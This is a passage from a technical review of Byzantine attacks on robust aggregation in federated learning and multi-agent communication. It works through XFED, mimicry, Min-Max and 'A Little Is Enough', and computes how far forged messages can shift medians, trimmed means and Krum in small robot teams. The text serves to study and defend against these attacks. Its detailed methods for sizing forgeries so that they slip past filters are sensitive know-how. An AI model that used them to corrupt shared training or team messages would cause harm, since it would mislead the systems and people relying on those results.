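In the attacks described so far, the corrupted workers all send the same vector, so they have to share information. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic in a system with a million devices, where an attacker who controls a fifth of them would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact without being noticed. In their attack, XFED, each compromised client works alone. It computes its honest update, then adds a vector of length μ that points in the opposite direction.

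The client sees no one else's update, so it can't measure the honest spread. Instead, it estimates μ from the successive global models that the server sends to everyone. For each coordinate, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a change from that median. The length of the resulting vector is μ. Mouri and colleagues reason that after enough rounds, two successive global models are about as far apart as two honest clients' models.

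With 20% of clients compromised, XFED's version with the reversed unit vector matched or beat the coordinated attacks in most settings. On CIFAR10, it lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 51.2 points, compared with 16.0 for Min-Max and 38.6 for "A Little Is Enough". Against MultiKrum, the three attacks had similar effects, with drops of 21.9, 20.6 and 22.4 points. FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with one it computes from its own small trusted dataset, was the most consistent defence. It limited the drop on CIFAR10 to 8.8 points.

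The results show that forgeries need not be identical to be effective. They are weaker evidence about vectors within the honest spread, because XFED never checks its guess against an honest vector. For normally distributed changes, four median absolute deviations are about 2.7 standard deviations. On MNIST with plain averaging, which filters nothing, XFED reduced accuracy by 81.4 points and Min-Max by 17.7. This large gap suggests that XFED's vectors were often longer than the distances between honest clients would allow.

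### Copying an honest worker

An attacker can copy an honest worker's vector, which avoids having to choose a size for the forgery. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced this as the mimic attack, in which all corrupted workers send exactly what one chosen honest worker sends. No test of that vector alone can reject the copy without also rejecting the original. A server that compared vectors could notice the duplicates, but it couldn't tell from the vectors which worker was being copied, and the attacker could hide the match by adding a little noise.

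Copying an honest worker's vector does harm because that vector is then counted several times. Suppose ten honest workers send +1, ten send −1, and five corrupted workers copy one of the workers that sent +1. The honest mean is 0, but the mean of all 25 values is 0.2 and the median is +1. If every worker drew a new value from the same source each round, the copied value would be +1 in some rounds and −1 in others, and the errors would largely cancel. The errors add up only if the copied worker differs from the rest in the same way every round, which happens when workers hold different data.

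The attacker therefore has to choose carefully which worker to copy. In the attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, it watches the honest vectors for about one pass over the data, finds the direction in which they vary most, and copies a worker whose vector lies far out in that direction. This requires more access than the other attacks because the attacker must see an honest worker's vector in each round before sending its own.

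They tested the attack on MNIST with 5 of 25 workers corrupted. In one version, all workers had the same mix of digits. In the other, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the workers, so each honest worker had little variety in its digits. The geometric median in the table is the point with the smallest total distance to all vectors.

| Aggregator | Accuracy under attack, same data mix | Accuracy under attack, data sorted by digit | Sorted data, with bucketing |
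|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Copying explains only part of the drop, since these rules perform poorly on sorted data even when everyone is honest. In a longer test without attackers, on data that were also unbalanced between digits, the median fell from 97.7% to 80.4% and Krum from 98.0% to 89.9%. Both rules rely on there being a typical worker, and no worker is typical when the data are sorted.

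Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. It randomly pairs the vectors and averages each pair before aggregation, which makes the inputs more alike. *Fixing by Mixing* objects that an unlucky pairing may barely reduce the differences, and that pairing can double the share of contaminated inputs if every forgery lands in a different pair. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no training method can guarantee removing the error entirely, because the server cannot tell an attacker's strange vector from that of an honest worker with unusual data.

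### The constructions compared

In the table, x̄ is the honest mean and σ the vector of honest standard deviations.

| Attack | Forged vector | What the attacker needs to know | Meaning of "within the spread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | x̄ + zσ or x̄ − zσ | Estimates of x̄ and σ; number of workers | Each coordinate is z standard deviations from the mean |
| Inner product manipulation | −c·x̄ | x̄, or an estimate of it | No built-in limit; holds when x̄ is small compared with σ |
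| Min-Max | x̄ + γp, largest γ allowed | Honest vectors, or a sample from its own workers | No farther from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other |
| Min-Sum | x̄ + γp, largest γ allowed | Honest vectors, or a sample from its own workers | No farther from x̄ than the farthest honest vector |
| Mimic | Copy of one honest vector | That worker's vector in every round; earlier vectors to choose the target | Identical to an honest vector |
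| XFED | Own honest update plus a push of length μ against it | Own data and past global models | A guess from past changes in the global model, never checked against honest vectors |

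## What changes when the vectors are messages and not gradients?

The formulas for these forgeries work on any list of numbers, so an attacker can use the same formulas to forge messages. But they were designed for distributed training, which differs from team communication in ways that affect how much harm a forgery does.

| | Gradients in training | Messages in a team |
|---|---|---|
| What honest senders report | Noisy estimates of one gradient | What each agent sees or intends |
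| Number of senders | About 25 to 50 in most tests, sometimes thousands | 2 to 20 in the tests discussed below |
| Who combines the vectors | One server | Each receiver separately |
| What the result feeds | A small step in the model's parameters | The receiver's next action |
| What happens to a small error | The parameters retain it | It affects an action at once and may then disappear |

### Noise or information

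In the usual model of training, every honest worker estimates the same gradient, with independent errors that average to zero. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) states this as a formal assumption. "A Little Is Enough" also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, according to *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on federated learning. Under these assumptions, the mean of the honest workers' estimates is close to the true gradient, and honest workers differ only because of error.

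The five robots fit this model because they all estimate the same meeting point, but agents in many teams don't all estimate the same thing. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) simulates drones and self-driving vehicles that detect objects by exchanging feature maps, the intermediate outputs of a neural network. All agents use the same network but see the scene from different places, so one vehicle's map may differ from the others because it contains a car that only that vehicle can see.

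An aggregator that favours middle values discards such information. With six vehicles and no attacker, replacing the mean with the median inside the receiver's network lowered the detection score from 92.9 to 90.8 out of 100. With two vehicles, the score barely changed.

Honest messages can also fall into groups. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which each honest value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but with an odd number of values, the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, even when everyone is honest. Messages from a team with two roles can split in the same way. If three scouts send +1 and two carriers send −1, the median is +1. If an attacker controls one scout and sends −1, the same value the two honest carriers sent, the median becomes −1.

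### How errors build up

Suppose a server averages 50 gradients, and ten of them are shifted by 1σ in the same direction every round. This moves the average by 0.2σ per round, which adds up to 20σ over 100 rounds. The random errors of the 40 honest workers typically add up to about 1.3σ over the same period. Later gradients partly correct the drift, so the real displacement is smaller, but what remains carries over in the model from round to round.

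Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some error must remain if the server's method does not use information about which worker sent what in earlier rounds. Their theorem requires at least four corrupted workers, and more as training goes on, so it would not apply to a single compromised sender even if messages behaved like gradients.

When a team's policies are fixed, a forged message doesn't change their parameters. If the robots recompute their meeting point from new messages every second, a shift of half a metre is still half a metre after 100 seconds. The error accumulates only if something else retains it. For instance, if a robot uses the combined message to decide how far to move each second, an error of half a metre per second puts it 50 metres off course after 100 seconds, unless it detects the mistake with its own sensors. A policy with memory can also carry forward the effects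 of old messages.

On the other hand, a team may have no time to recover from a single wrong decision, which can cause a collision at a junction. In training, one bad round among thousands hardly matters.

### The budget in a small team

The budget formula from "A Little Is Enough" depends on the number of senders. The table uses the reviewer's version, where n is the number of messages combined (including the receiver's own), m is the number of forged messages, and s is the number of honest values that must lie above the forged value. The last column assumes that honest values are independent and normally distributed, and that all forgeries are identical and placed exactly at the budget.

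| Compromised senders | s | (n − m − s)/(n − m) | Budget z | Chance that the forged value is the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2 | 2/4 | 0 | 38% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 1 of 9 | 4 | 4/8 | 0 | 27% |
| 2 of 9 | 3 | 4/7 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 3 of 9 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.43 | 63% |
| 4 of 9 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.84 | 67% |

With one compromised sender in any odd-sized group, the budget is 0. For the forged value to become the median, half of the honest values must lie above it, and the attacker can expect that only if it sends the honest mean. In a group of five robots, a forged value 1.2σ above the mean has only a 6% chance of becoming the median.

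A budget of 0 therefore means that the attacker cannot expect its own value to be the median, but it can still do harm. When the fifth robot replaced its real estimate of 9.5 with 11.2, the median rose from 9.7 to 10.2 because the forgery changed which honest value was in the middle.

Published limits on z for small groups do not always match the formula. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* used 0.3 for four corrupted workers among ten, where the reviewer's version of the formula gives 0.43. Anyone testing the attack on a small team would probably have to choose z by hand, as *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) does with a value of 1.5, and then check that the forged messages still look ordinary as a whole.

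### Attacks that need no majority

Min-Max carries over better to messages because its limit depends only on distances between vectors. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) gives the condition, which does not include the number of corrupted workers.

A small team doesn't reduce this limit much, if at all. In a long message with independent coordinates, Min-Max allows a shift of about σ per coordinate when there are many honest messages. With only h honest messages, their average lies slightly closer to each one, so the limit rises to σ√(1 + 1/h), which is 1.12σ for four messages and 1.01σ for 40. For a message with a single number, the limit is the most extreme honest value, which for four normal values lies on average 1.03σ above the mean. In both cases, one compromised sender among five can shift its message by about one standard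 deviation, while the 2019 formula allows no shift.

An attack on Krum also doesn't need a majority of workers, and Baruch and colleagues point out that one corrupted worker can be enough. But a single forged message has no identical copies to lower its score, so the high success rate against Krum in training may not carry over to a team with one compromised sender.

An attacker using mimicry needs only one honest message to copy. The attack does the most harm when honest senders keep differing in the same way, as agents with different viewpoints often do. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a version that copies the outlying honest vector with the most honest vectors around it, so that more extreme honest vectors help to hide the copies. This was often the most damaging of the five attacks tested against several defences.

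The compromised robot could do something similar by copying 10.2, which leaves 11.0 as the most extreme value. The five values are then 9.1, 9.7, 10.2, 10.2 and 11.0, and their median is 10.2, the same as when the robot sent 11.2.

Copying an honest teammate's message works less well when the message describes the sender. Two robots cannot stand in the same place, and a drone north of a building should not report the view from the south. In Tu and colleagues' system, receivers convert all feature maps to a common coordinate frame before combining them. This lets them compare maps from different viewpoints, but a copied map might show objects that the compromised agent could not have seen.

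### Where honest differences come from

Gradients from workers with similar data differ mainly because each worker draws its examples at random. Messages differ for several reasons, some of which persist much longer than others.

| Source of variation | Between senders at one step | In one sender's messages over time |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Yes | Yes |
| Different views | Yes | Little, until the agents or objects move |
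| Different roles | Yes | Little, until the roles change |
| Changing situation | Little, if all agents notice it together | Yes |

When workers train on similar data, their gradients in one round differ from each other about as much as one worker's gradients vary randomly over nearby rounds, since every gradient comes from the same source. In a team, these two spreads can be very different, so a forged message can look normal next to the other teammates' messages but strange next to the sender's own messages from nearby rounds, or the reverse.

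Suppose each robot has a fixed calibration error, with a standard deviation of 1 metre across the team, plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in every message. The spread between senders is then √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02 metres. The fifth robot's sensor reads half a metre low, so it reports values close to 9.5 while the true coordinate stays at 10.0. If it then sends 11.2, that value is only 1.2 of the team's standard deviations from the true coordinate, but 8.5 of the robot's own standard deviations from its usual report.

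The reverse happens when the situation changes during a mission. If the meeting point moves evenly between 0 and 100 metres, a single robot's reports over that time have a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of about 29. The forged 25.0 is less than one standard deviation from that robot's average, but it is still an outlier when the other robots are reporting values around 10.

Fixed differences in view or calibration enlarge the honest spread σ, so an attacker can shift its message further and stay within that spread. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre and different views add an independent error of 2 metres, σ rises from 1 metre to √5, or about 2.2 metres, and a shift of 1σ more than doubles. But the same differences give each sender a recognisable history, which a receiver that remembers past messages might use against the attacker.

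### Estimating the spread from one robot

In training, an attacker can estimate μ and σ from its own workers' honest gradients. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) also describes this option. Twelve corrupted workers provide 12 samples, but a single compromised robot provides only its own honest message. That one sample can't be used to estimate σ, and it typically differs from μ by about 1σ. A NeurIPS reviewer of "A Little Is Enough" asked what share of workers counts as "representative". A single sender isn't representative when agents have different views or roles.

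The attacker therefore has to overhear its teammates. If it receives the four honest robots' estimates and treats them as independent and normally distributed, its error in the mean is typically σ/√4, or half a standard deviation. Its estimate of σ is 8% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 39% of the true value, and in 95% of cases lies between 0.27 and 1.77 times the true σ. In the running example, the four robots' estimates give a σ of 0.8 metres instead of 1, so an attacker aiming for z = 1.2 would send about 10.96 metres instead of 11.2.

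Watching for longer helps the attacker estimate σ if the errors are new at each step. With four messages at each of ten steps, the error in the estimate falls to about 13%. If the differences come from fixed calibration errors, the attacker keeps seeing the same four errors and learns little more about how much robots differ in general.

These errors matter less if the attacker can read the current messages before sending its own. The receiver will combine those four values, so the attacker can calculate the result exactly without knowing the true σ. A receiver with no other information has to judge what is normal from the same few values.

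Timing can prevent this. Ma and Li (2023), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that all agents may send at the same moment, so an agent that waited for the others' messages would block the exchange. Their attacker instead uses messages from the previous step, which works if messages change slowly. If the meeting point moves 3 metres between steps and σ is 1 metre, the old mean is 3σ away from the new one.

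In federated learning, the server also sends the attacker the combined model in each round, and XFED uses it to estimate the size of its push. In a team, each receiver keeps its own combined message, and the attacker sees at most how the receiver acts on it.

### Finding a harmful direction

To do the most harm, an attacker needs to know which direction to push a message, as well as how far it can move. Suppose a message has 64 independent numbers, and the receiver's choice depends mainly on one particular combination of them. If the attacker pushes the message 8σ in a random direction, it typically moves only 8σ/√64, or 1σ, along that combination. Honest messages vary by that much, and the push is as likely to help as to harm. An 8σ push in exactly the right direction would move the message eight times as far along that combination.

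The attack in "A Little Is Enough" disrupted training by raising every parameter, without using any knowledge of what each one does. In a learned message, the order and signs of the numbers are largely accidents of training. Tu and colleagues note that two networks can put the same information in different places in their feature maps. Raising every number therefore moves the message in a direction that is nearly random for the receiver.

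An experiment with two vehicles, one of them compromised, measured how much this matters. The attacker could change each number by at most 0.1. Random noise of that size had no effect on detection.

| Attacker's knowledge | Detection score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2 |
| Its own network, trained separately for the same task | 81.3 |
| The same, but trained to imitate intercepted messages | 72.5 |
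| The receiver's actual network | 7.6 |

The attacker imitated the intercepted messages by training a second network to tell them from its own, then adjusting its own messages until the two kinds looked alike. The results show that two changes of the same permitted size can have very different effects. They do not show how much harm a message within the spread of honest messages would do, because the limit of 0.1 applies to the distance from the original message.

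An attacker who takes over a robot can read its network, and if the whole team uses the same one, this reveals how the others will interpret that robot's messages. Ma and Li's attacker exploits this by treating its own agent as the victim and calculating which small changes to incoming messages would turn that agent away from its best action. It averages these changes over the senders, keeps only the sign of each average, and adds a fixed amount in those directions to its own outgoing message.

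In a game in which two agents look for stationary prey on a 3 × 3 grid, this lowered the win rate from 100% to 72.8%. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to generate harmful messages without access to any agent's network. With the same limit on changes, that method lowered the win rate only to 98.0%. The game is tiny, and with two agents there is only one incoming message, so a median or filter has nothing to compare it with.

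The attacker also has to know when a wrong action matters. Standen and colleagues simulated up to 20 cars on a road network with four junctions, where the reward without an attack was −28.2. One attack changed the victim's action at every attacked step, yet the reward fell only to between −29.1 and −29.4. Another changed the action at 99% of attacked steps, and the reward fell to between −170 and −211. The cars could only stop or go, and both attacks targeted a similar share of steps, so the difference must come from which cars were attacked and when. Both attackers had full access to the cars' networks, which a single compromised teammate may not have.

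### When messages are symbols

Some teams send symbols from a fixed list instead of arbitrary numbers. In RIAL, one of the two communication methods that Standen and colleagues attacked, agents learn which symbol to send. Each symbol is a pair of numbers, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the closest pairs are 2 apart. The attack could move a message by at most 1, so every altered message was one that no honest agent would send. A receiver that accepted only symbols on the list could reject them all.

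A realistic forgery has to replace one valid symbol with another, and standard deviations don't reliably show which replacements look ordinary. Suppose agents send "go" as 0 and "wait" as 1, and honest agents send "wait" 20% of the time. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. A forgery one standard deviation above the mean (z = 1) would be 0.6, which is not a valid symbol. "Wait" is two standard deviations above the mean, which would be rare in a normal distribution, but honest agents send it 20% of the time.

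How well a forged symbol blends in depends on how often honest agents send it in the same situation. A forged "wait" is unremarkable, but a third symbol meaning "emergency" would stand out at a quiet junction if honest agents never send it there. Unlike with continuous messages, the attacker cannot choose a value between two symbols.

The receiver can combine such symbols by majority vote. With four honest agents voting independently and a compromised fifth that always sends "wait", the forged vote decides the outcome when the honest agents split two to two, which happens 15% of the time. In a fifth of those cases, the compromised agent would have sent "wait" even if it were honest, so the forgery changes the decision about 12% of the time.

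## How far can such messages move a median, a trimmed mean or a distance filter?

For five robots and one forger, the answer follows from a short calculation. Measure each estimate from the true coordinate in units of σ. The four honest estimates are then independent draws from the standard normal distribution. After sorting, their average positions are called expected order statistics. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives them as an integral. The r-th largest of n values has the mean

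E(r, n) = n!/((r − 1)!(n − r)!) · ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))^(r−1) Φ(x)^(n−r) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and the integral runs over all x. For n = 4, a table from the University of Washington lists 1.03 and 0.30 for the two largest values. By symmetry, the two smallest average −0.30 and −1.03.

### One forged message among five

If the attacker sends a very high value, it takes the top place in the sorted list, and the median is the third-lowest honest value, which averages 0.30σ. If the fifth robot reported honestly, the median would average zero. One forger can therefore move the median by at most about 0.30σ on average.

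An attacker who can read the other messages can get the full effect without sending a high value, by copying the third honest value, as the compromised robot did with 10.2. That value is typically closer to the true coordinate than about three-quarters of honest messages are.

The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops the smallest and the largest of the five values. If the forgery equals or exceeds the largest honest value, the rule averages the upper three honest values:

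(−0.30 + 0.30 + 1.03)/3 = 0.34.

A lower forgery would replace the 1.03 in this sum and reduce it, while a higher one changes nothing because the rule drops it. The attacker therefore gets the maximum of 0.34σ by matching the largest honest value.

At that same value, the plain mean moves by 1.03σ/5, or about 0.21σ. But the shift has no maximum, because every further σ in the forgery adds 0.2σ. The forged 25.0, which was 15σ out, moves the mean by 3σ.

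An attacker who cannot read the current messages must choose z in advance. As z increases, the median moves with the forgery only while the forgery is the middle value, which has probability 6Φ(z)²(1 − Φ(z))². The trimmed mean moves one-third as fast as the forgery while the forgery is neither the smallest nor the largest value. Integrating the expected rates of movement from 0 to z gives the average shifts.

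| Forged value (z) | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median | Shift of the trimmed mean, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10σ | 0.17σ | 0.14σ |
| 1.0 | 0.20σ | 0.26σ | 0.25σ |
| 1.2 | 0.24σ | 0.28σ | 0.27σ |
| 1.5 | 0.30σ | 0.29σ | 0.31σ |
| 2.0 | 0.40σ | 0.30σ | 0.33σ |
| 3.0 | 0.60σ | 0.30σ | 0.34σ |
| 15.0 | 3.00σ | 0.30σ | 0.34σ |

At z = 1, the attacker gets almost nine-tenths of the largest possible shift in the median, so it has little reason to risk a more conspicuous message.

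Both robust rules protect the team against large forgeries, but up to a z of about 1.5, forged messages move them slightly more than they move the plain mean. This fits the experiments on "A Little Is Enough", in which plain averaging lost the least accuracy.

### Comparing the shift with ordinary error

Even without an attack, the median of five honest estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.54σ. One can calculate this from expected products of order statistics, such as those in Teichroew's *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (1956). The attacker's average shift of 0.30σ is a little over half of that standard deviation. In the next table, the forger sends a copy of the largest honest value, and the typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the true coordinate, which includes random error and the average shift.

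| Aggregator | Typical error, all honest | Average shift under attack | Typical error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45σ | 0.21σ | 0.55σ |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 0.48σ | 0.34σ | 0.63σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.54σ | 0.30σ | 0.67σ |

For a single decision, the attack makes the median's typical error about a quarter larger. Someone who compared one output with the true position would have no reason to suspect an attack, because honest mistakes alone often produce a larger error.

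The shift matters more when it has the same direction at every step and the outputs are added up, as a server does in training. The attacked median has a standard deviation of 0.60σ. If honest errors are independent across steps, the sum of T medians has a random error of about 0.60σ√T and a bias of 0.30σT. The bias is therefore larger than the random error from the fifth step on.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, construct a case in which the bias never goes away. Two honest participants and one attacker repeatedly choose a shared number. One honest participant wants it to be σ and the other wants −σ, so the best compromise is 0. The number starts at σ. At each step, the first participant sends σ, the second sends a slightly lower number, and the attacker copies the first, as in the mimic attack. The geometric median, which for single numbers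 is the ordinary median, so returns σ every time. The group's loss exceeds that of the best compromise by ½σ² per step, or ½σ²T over T steps.

The harm comes from a lasting disagreement between honest participants, which the attacker settles in one side's favour. Dong and colleagues also prove that the total extra loss grows more slowly than T if honest participants' losses are independent draws from one distribution and the participants use momentum, which averages their gradients over past steps. Momentum helps in this case because averaging over time removes random differences between honest participants, though it doesn't remove permanent ones.

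### More senders and more forgers

The same order statistics give the shifts for other teams. In the next table, every forger sends the largest honest value, and the trimmed mean drops one value from each end per forger.

| Compromised senders | Contamination fraction ε | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median | Shift of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.21σ | 0.30σ | 0.34σ |
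| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.34σ | 0.85σ | 0.85σ |
| 1 of 9 | 11% | 0.16σ | 0.15σ | 0.20σ |
| 2 of 9 | 22% | 0.30σ | 0.35σ | 0.42σ |
| 3 of 9 | 33% | 0.42σ | 0.64σ | 0.70σ |
| 4 of 9 | 44% | 0.52σ | 1.16σ | 1.16σ |

(The University of Washington table has 0.346 for the largest of three values, which must be a misprint. Cook's integral gives 0.846, the figure behind the second row.)

A second forger among the five robots nearly triples the shift of the median. When two forged values lie above all three honest ones, the median is the highest honest value. The average shifts given here for the median and the trimmed mean are the largest that any forgeries can cause, even those outside the honest spread. Larger forgeries would shift the mean further.

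Adding teammates helps if the number of forgers stays fixed. If the share of forgers stays the same, the shift barely changes while the random error shrinks. Yin and colleagues prove a general version of this for distributed training. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

(standard deviation of one machine's estimate) × (α + 1/√m),

where m is the number of machines and α is the share that is corrupted. The term 1/√m is the honest noise, which more machines average away. The α term stays. In a team of 100 robots with 20 compromised, the median shifts by about 0.32σ, although its random error without an attack would be only 0.13σ. A bias that a team of five could mistake for noise is by far the larger error in a team of 100.

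### When a distance filter prefers the forgery

Krum needs a separate calculation, since it returns a whole message instead of combining several. Let each message have d independent coordinates, each with variance σ². The expected squared distance from an honest message to the honest mean is then dσ², the same starting point as in Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. Two honest messages x and y differ in each coordinate by a random amount with variance σ² + σ², so

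E‖x − y‖² = 2dσ².

A forged message v lies exactly zσ from the mean in every coordinate. Its difference from x has a fixed part, zσ, and a random part with variance σ². Therefore

E‖x − v‖² = (1 + z²)dσ².

This is less than 2dσ² whenever z is below 1, so the forgery is closer to a typical honest message than another honest message would be. The forger replaces the random error that an honest message has in every coordinate with a smaller, deliberate offset.

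With five senders, one of them a forger, Krum scores each message by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. At z = 0.5, the forgery's two neighbours are both honest, each at an expected squared distance of 1.25dσ², so its score is 2.5dσ². An honest message's nearest neighbours are the forgery and another honest message, so its score is 1.25dσ² + 2dσ², or 3.25dσ². Krum returns the message with the lowest score, which here would be the forgery.

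These are expected values, and actual distances vary. With 64 coordinates, the squared distance between two honest messages has a standard deviation of 18% of its mean, so Krum will sometimes choose an honest message. With 10,000 coordinates, the figure is 1.4%, and Krum chooses the forgery almost every time. At z = 1 the forgery loses its advantage. For Krum to choose its message reliably, a lone attacker needs a z well below 1 unless the message is very long.

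When the attack succeeds, Krum's output moves by the full zσ in every coordinate. For the 64-number message with z = 0.5, it moves a total distance of 4σ, compared with about 1.4σ for the median. But an ordinary honest message lies about 8σ from the mean, so the attacker's message is more accurate than the one Krum would otherwise have returned. The attacker gains control over the direction of the error, which helps only if the error accumulates from step to step or the attacker has found a direction the receiver is sensitive to.

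MultiKrum with m = 4 averages the forgery with three honest messages, which reduces the shift to about a quarter of zσ.

When messages have only one coordinate, expected distances can't reliably predict which one Krum will choose, but an attacker who sees the honest messages can calculate the scores. In the running example, suppose the compromised robot sends 10.9. Its two nearest neighbours are 11.0 and 10.2, so its score is 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50. The lowest honest score is 0.61, for 9.7, so Krum returns 10.9. That is 0.9 m from the honest mean, whereas the same robot could not have moved the median above 10.2 or the trimmed mean above 10.3. This attack also has a limit, because if the robot sends 11.1, its score rises to 0.82 and Krum returns 9.7 instead.

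Several forgers who send identical messages can push further. Each forgery then has f − 1 copies at distance zero, and only n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours count towards its score. When z is above 1, an honest message's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours are all honest. The forgeries have the lower expected score if

The inequality (n − 2f − 1)(1 + z²) < 2(n − f − 2) simplifies to z² < (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1).

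"A Little Is Enough" used z = 1 in its CIFAR10 test, with 10 forgers among 51, which is below the formula's limit of 1.26. Its MNIST test, with 12 forgers, used z = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.36, yet Krum still did worst there. The formula assumes independent coordinates, which real gradients do not have, so it is only a guide.

Krum was also the weakest of these rules against small forgeries in later experiments. In a test on MNIST in *Fixing by Mixing*, 4 of 17 workers used a version of the "A Little Is Enough" attack that optimises the size of the forgery, and the honest workers held very different data. Accuracy was 98% without an attack. Under attack, it was 76% with the trimmed mean, 69% with the median and 10% with Krum, which is no better than guessing among ten digits.

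### Guarantees for any set of honest messages

The averages above depend on honest messages following a normal distribution. *Fixing by Mixing* introduces a guarantee that doesn't. An aggregator F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summed over the vectors in S,

where x̄_S is the mean of the group. The receiver doesn't know which group is the honest one, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the honest vectors, so the smallest κ that holds is the worst-case ratio that Bareilles and colleagues use. The forged vectors do not appear on that side and can be anything at all without weakening the guarantee.

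The paper's proofs give a value of κ for each rule. For five messages and one forgery, a direct calculation gives the smallest possible κ.

| Aggregator | κ in the proofs | Value for n = 5, f = 1 | Smallest κ that holds for single numbers, n = 5, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 1 |
| Krum (variant that discards f vectors) | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8 | At least 1 |
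| Any rule | At least f/(n − 2f) | At least 0.33 | At least 0.33 |

In this case, no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the trimmed mean, whose largest error is 0.58 times the root-mean-square spread of the honest messages. The general proof gives a limit of 1.63 times the spread, almost three times as high. For small teams, such formulas are more useful for showing that the error has a limit than for predicting its size.

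The median does worst when the team splits into two equal camps and the forger joins one of them, as in the mimic example. With two honest agents at −1, two at +1 and the forger at +1, the median misses the honest mean by the entire spread, while the trimmed mean misses it by a third of the spread. When messages are normally distributed, however, the median shifts slightly less than the trimmed mean. Which of the two is safer depends on whether honest messages cluster around one value or several.

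An example with five robots and one forged message shows why no rule can do better than f/(n − 2f), which is one-third here. Suppose four robots send 10 and one sends 11. If the 11 is forged, the honest messages have zero variance, and the definition requires an output of exactly 10. But one of the 10s might be the forgery instead. The receiver sees the same five numbers in both cases, so it must still output 10. The honest messages are then 10, 10, 10 and 11, with a mean of 10.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, one-third of the variance.

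That ambiguity is also why every bound of this kind grows with the honest variance. When honest messages differ more, the situations that could have produced what the receiver sees are farther apart. Scaling gives a simple check: if every distance between the messages doubles, including the forged ones, the shifts in the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also double, while the forgeries remain just as ordinary relative to the honest spread.

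Other guarantees have the same form. Dong and colleagues bound the error by a constant times the largest honest deviation instead of the average one. Xie and colleagues prove for gradients that the output still points the right way on average if the true gradient is long enough compared with σ√d. For five senders and one forger, it must be longer than 2σ√d for the median and 4.2σ√d for Krum. With 64 coordinates, these thresholds are 16σ and 34σ. If honest senders disagree so much that the threshold exceeds the gradient's length, the theorem doesn't apply, though the rule may still work.

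### A limit that no aggregator can beat

For one normally distributed coordinate and a large team, the maximum bias a forger can force on the best possible rule is known exactly. The result goes back to Peter Huber's 1964 work, and *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) derives it in two steps.

The calculation for the median comes first. A share 1 − ε of the messages is honest, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and all forged messages lie far enough up to be above the median. If the median is b above μ, the honest messages below it make up half of all messages:

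(1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, so b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Φ⁻¹ of a share is the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. With ε = 0.2, the share is 0.625 and b is 0.32σ, close to the 0.30σ for one forger among five. With ε = 0.4, b is 0.97σ, compared with 0.85σ for two forgers among five. When ε is small, b is about 1.25εσ, so each percentage point of contamination adds roughly 0.0125σ to b.

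To show that other rules cannot improve on this, we compare two cases. The honest mean is b below some midpoint in the first and b above it in the second. The attacker wants the receiver to see the same distribution of messages in both.

When ε = 0.2, 80% of all messages are honest. In the upper world, 62.5% of the honest messages lie above the midpoint, which is half of all messages (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The other 37.5%, or 30% of all messages, lie below it. The lower world is the mirror image. The upper world's honest messages above the midpoint and the lower world's honest messages below it each make up 50% of all messages, so together they form a complete distribution.

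The forgers can produce this distribution in either world. In the lower world, honest messages make up all of the lower half and 30 of the 50 percentage points in the upper half. The forged messages, 20% of the total, make up the rest. In the upper world, the forged messages fill the gap below the midpoint instead.

The receiver therefore sees the same thing whether the honest mean is b below the midpoint or b above it. Any estimate is at least b away from one of these two values, and the midpoint is exactly b away from both. The median's worst-case bias is b, so no rule has a smaller one.

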